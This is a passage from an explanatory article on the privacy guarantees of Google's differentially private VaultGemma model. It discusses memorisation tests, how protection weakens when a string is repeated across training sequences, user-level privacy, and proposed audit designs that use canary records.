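The loss in accuracy varies by task. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* reports an average factual accuracy score of 39.5% for VaultGemma on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for the much older GPT-2 1.5B. On AI topics, the scores were 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7%, respectively.

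Google also ran an extraction test on about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data and found no exact or approximate memorisation. The same kind of test had detected some in every earlier Gemma model. If the samples were random, finding none would still be consistent with a true rate of three in a million, which would mean tens of thousands of memorised sequences in the full dataset of 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences. More importantly, a random sample contains few of the heavily repeated texts that models memorise most easily.

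Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested 14,460 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile and whose first half was always followed by the same second half. VaultGemma, the differentially private model, completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model of similar size, and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

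The comparison suggests that private training reduces memorisation of repeated text, but does not show by how much. Gemma 2 2B has more parameters than VaultGemma, which usually means more memorisation, and Llama was trained on different data. Outsiders also do not know how often each passage appears in VaultGemma's training data. Some completions may have been predictable without memorisation, although one was the second half of a cryptographic hash, which no model could plausibly guess.

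Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Mark is". They matched details in two of the replies to real people, but acknowledge that this does not prove memorisation because they could not check the training data.

### Why protecting a sequence may not protect a person

Diwan and colleagues' results do not contradict VaultGemma's guarantee, which treats repeated sequences as separate records. If the same string appears in k sequences, applying the definition k times gives a guarantee with parameters kε and

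δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

For a string too random to guess, the second parameter is effectively the highest chance that the model will reproduce it. The table applies this formula to Google's figures.

| Training sequences that contain the string | Highest chance that VaultGemma reproduces it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 7 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 120 |
| 12 | 46% |
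| 13 or more | No limit |

The protection is strong for a secret that appears once or a few times, but it disappears quickly at around ten copies. The full trade-off curve might give tighter limits for repeated text than this single pair of parameters. Even a secret in only one document can lose much of the protection, because Google splits long documents into several sequences. A 10,000-token court judgment that repeats a patient's identity number throughout would fill about ten sequences.

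Google acknowledges that if many sequences contain a fact, VaultGemma will generally be able to provide it. DP-SGD cannot distinguish between a widely repeated fact that users want the model to provide, such as the date of a famous battle, and one that a person wants kept private, such as a home address that has spread across many websites.

If the developer knows who supplied each text, the guarantee can cover all of a user's texts together rather than each example separately. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that protecting only single examples may let a model memorise a bank account number that recurs in one customer's messages. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) says that many papers overlook this problem by assuming that each user contributes only one record.

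Smaller models can already be fine-tuned with protection for each user. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) does this with a 355-million-parameter model and the Enron emails, at ε values from 1 to 5. At ε = 1, choosing a better mixture of public pretraining data lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, by about 13%. To save memory, the researchers fine-tuned only the last two layers and the output layer.

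The user who supplies a text may not be the person it describes. One option in *How to DP-fy Your Data* treats each email as belonging only to its sender. If five managers write about an employee's illness, the guarantee for each manager does not fully protect the employee. To give the employee the same protection as a user, the developer would have to find every text that mentions the employee, including those that use a nickname or only a job title, which is not feasible for web data.

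### What a sound measurement would need

The developer of a large language model is in the best position to measure its leakage, but has to prepare before training. If the developer removed duplicates from the collected texts and then kept a random sample out of training, the texts in that sample would match the training texts in date and source. An outside auditor could then test attacks fairly, given both sets of texts and access to the model's token probabilities.

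The developer should also plant canaries in the run that produces the released model. Some should be invented people, to measure the risk to people and not only to texts. Each person's details would appear in one, five, ten or more documents, in different words each time, and a matching group would be left out of the training data. The auditor could then measure how often the model reveals a detail, and how well an attacker who pools all of a person's documents can detect that the person was included. With 3,000 invented people in each group, the standard error of the AUC would be less than 0.01, so even an AUC of 0.55 would be clearly distinguishable from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

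This test would still measure the average risk for each type of canary. To find out whether a few real texts are much more exposed, researchers could repeat the 20,000-model experiment with small language models and calculate a true positive rate for each text. Including texts with known numbers of copies would show how quickly the risk grows with repetition. Hayes and colleagues have already trained thousands of models at this scale, so the experiment is possible, although the results might not hold for much larger models.

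For a model already in use, the developer could let an auditor search the training data under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could count how many sequences contain a person's name, address or account number, and use the counts to work out what the published guarantee means for that person. If the model has no guarantee, the auditor could test random strings from the data against newly generated ones, as Rossi and colleagues propose. Without access to the data, an outsider can still demonstrate a leak by extracting a secret that the model could not have guessed, but learns little about how much the model leaks if the attempt fails.
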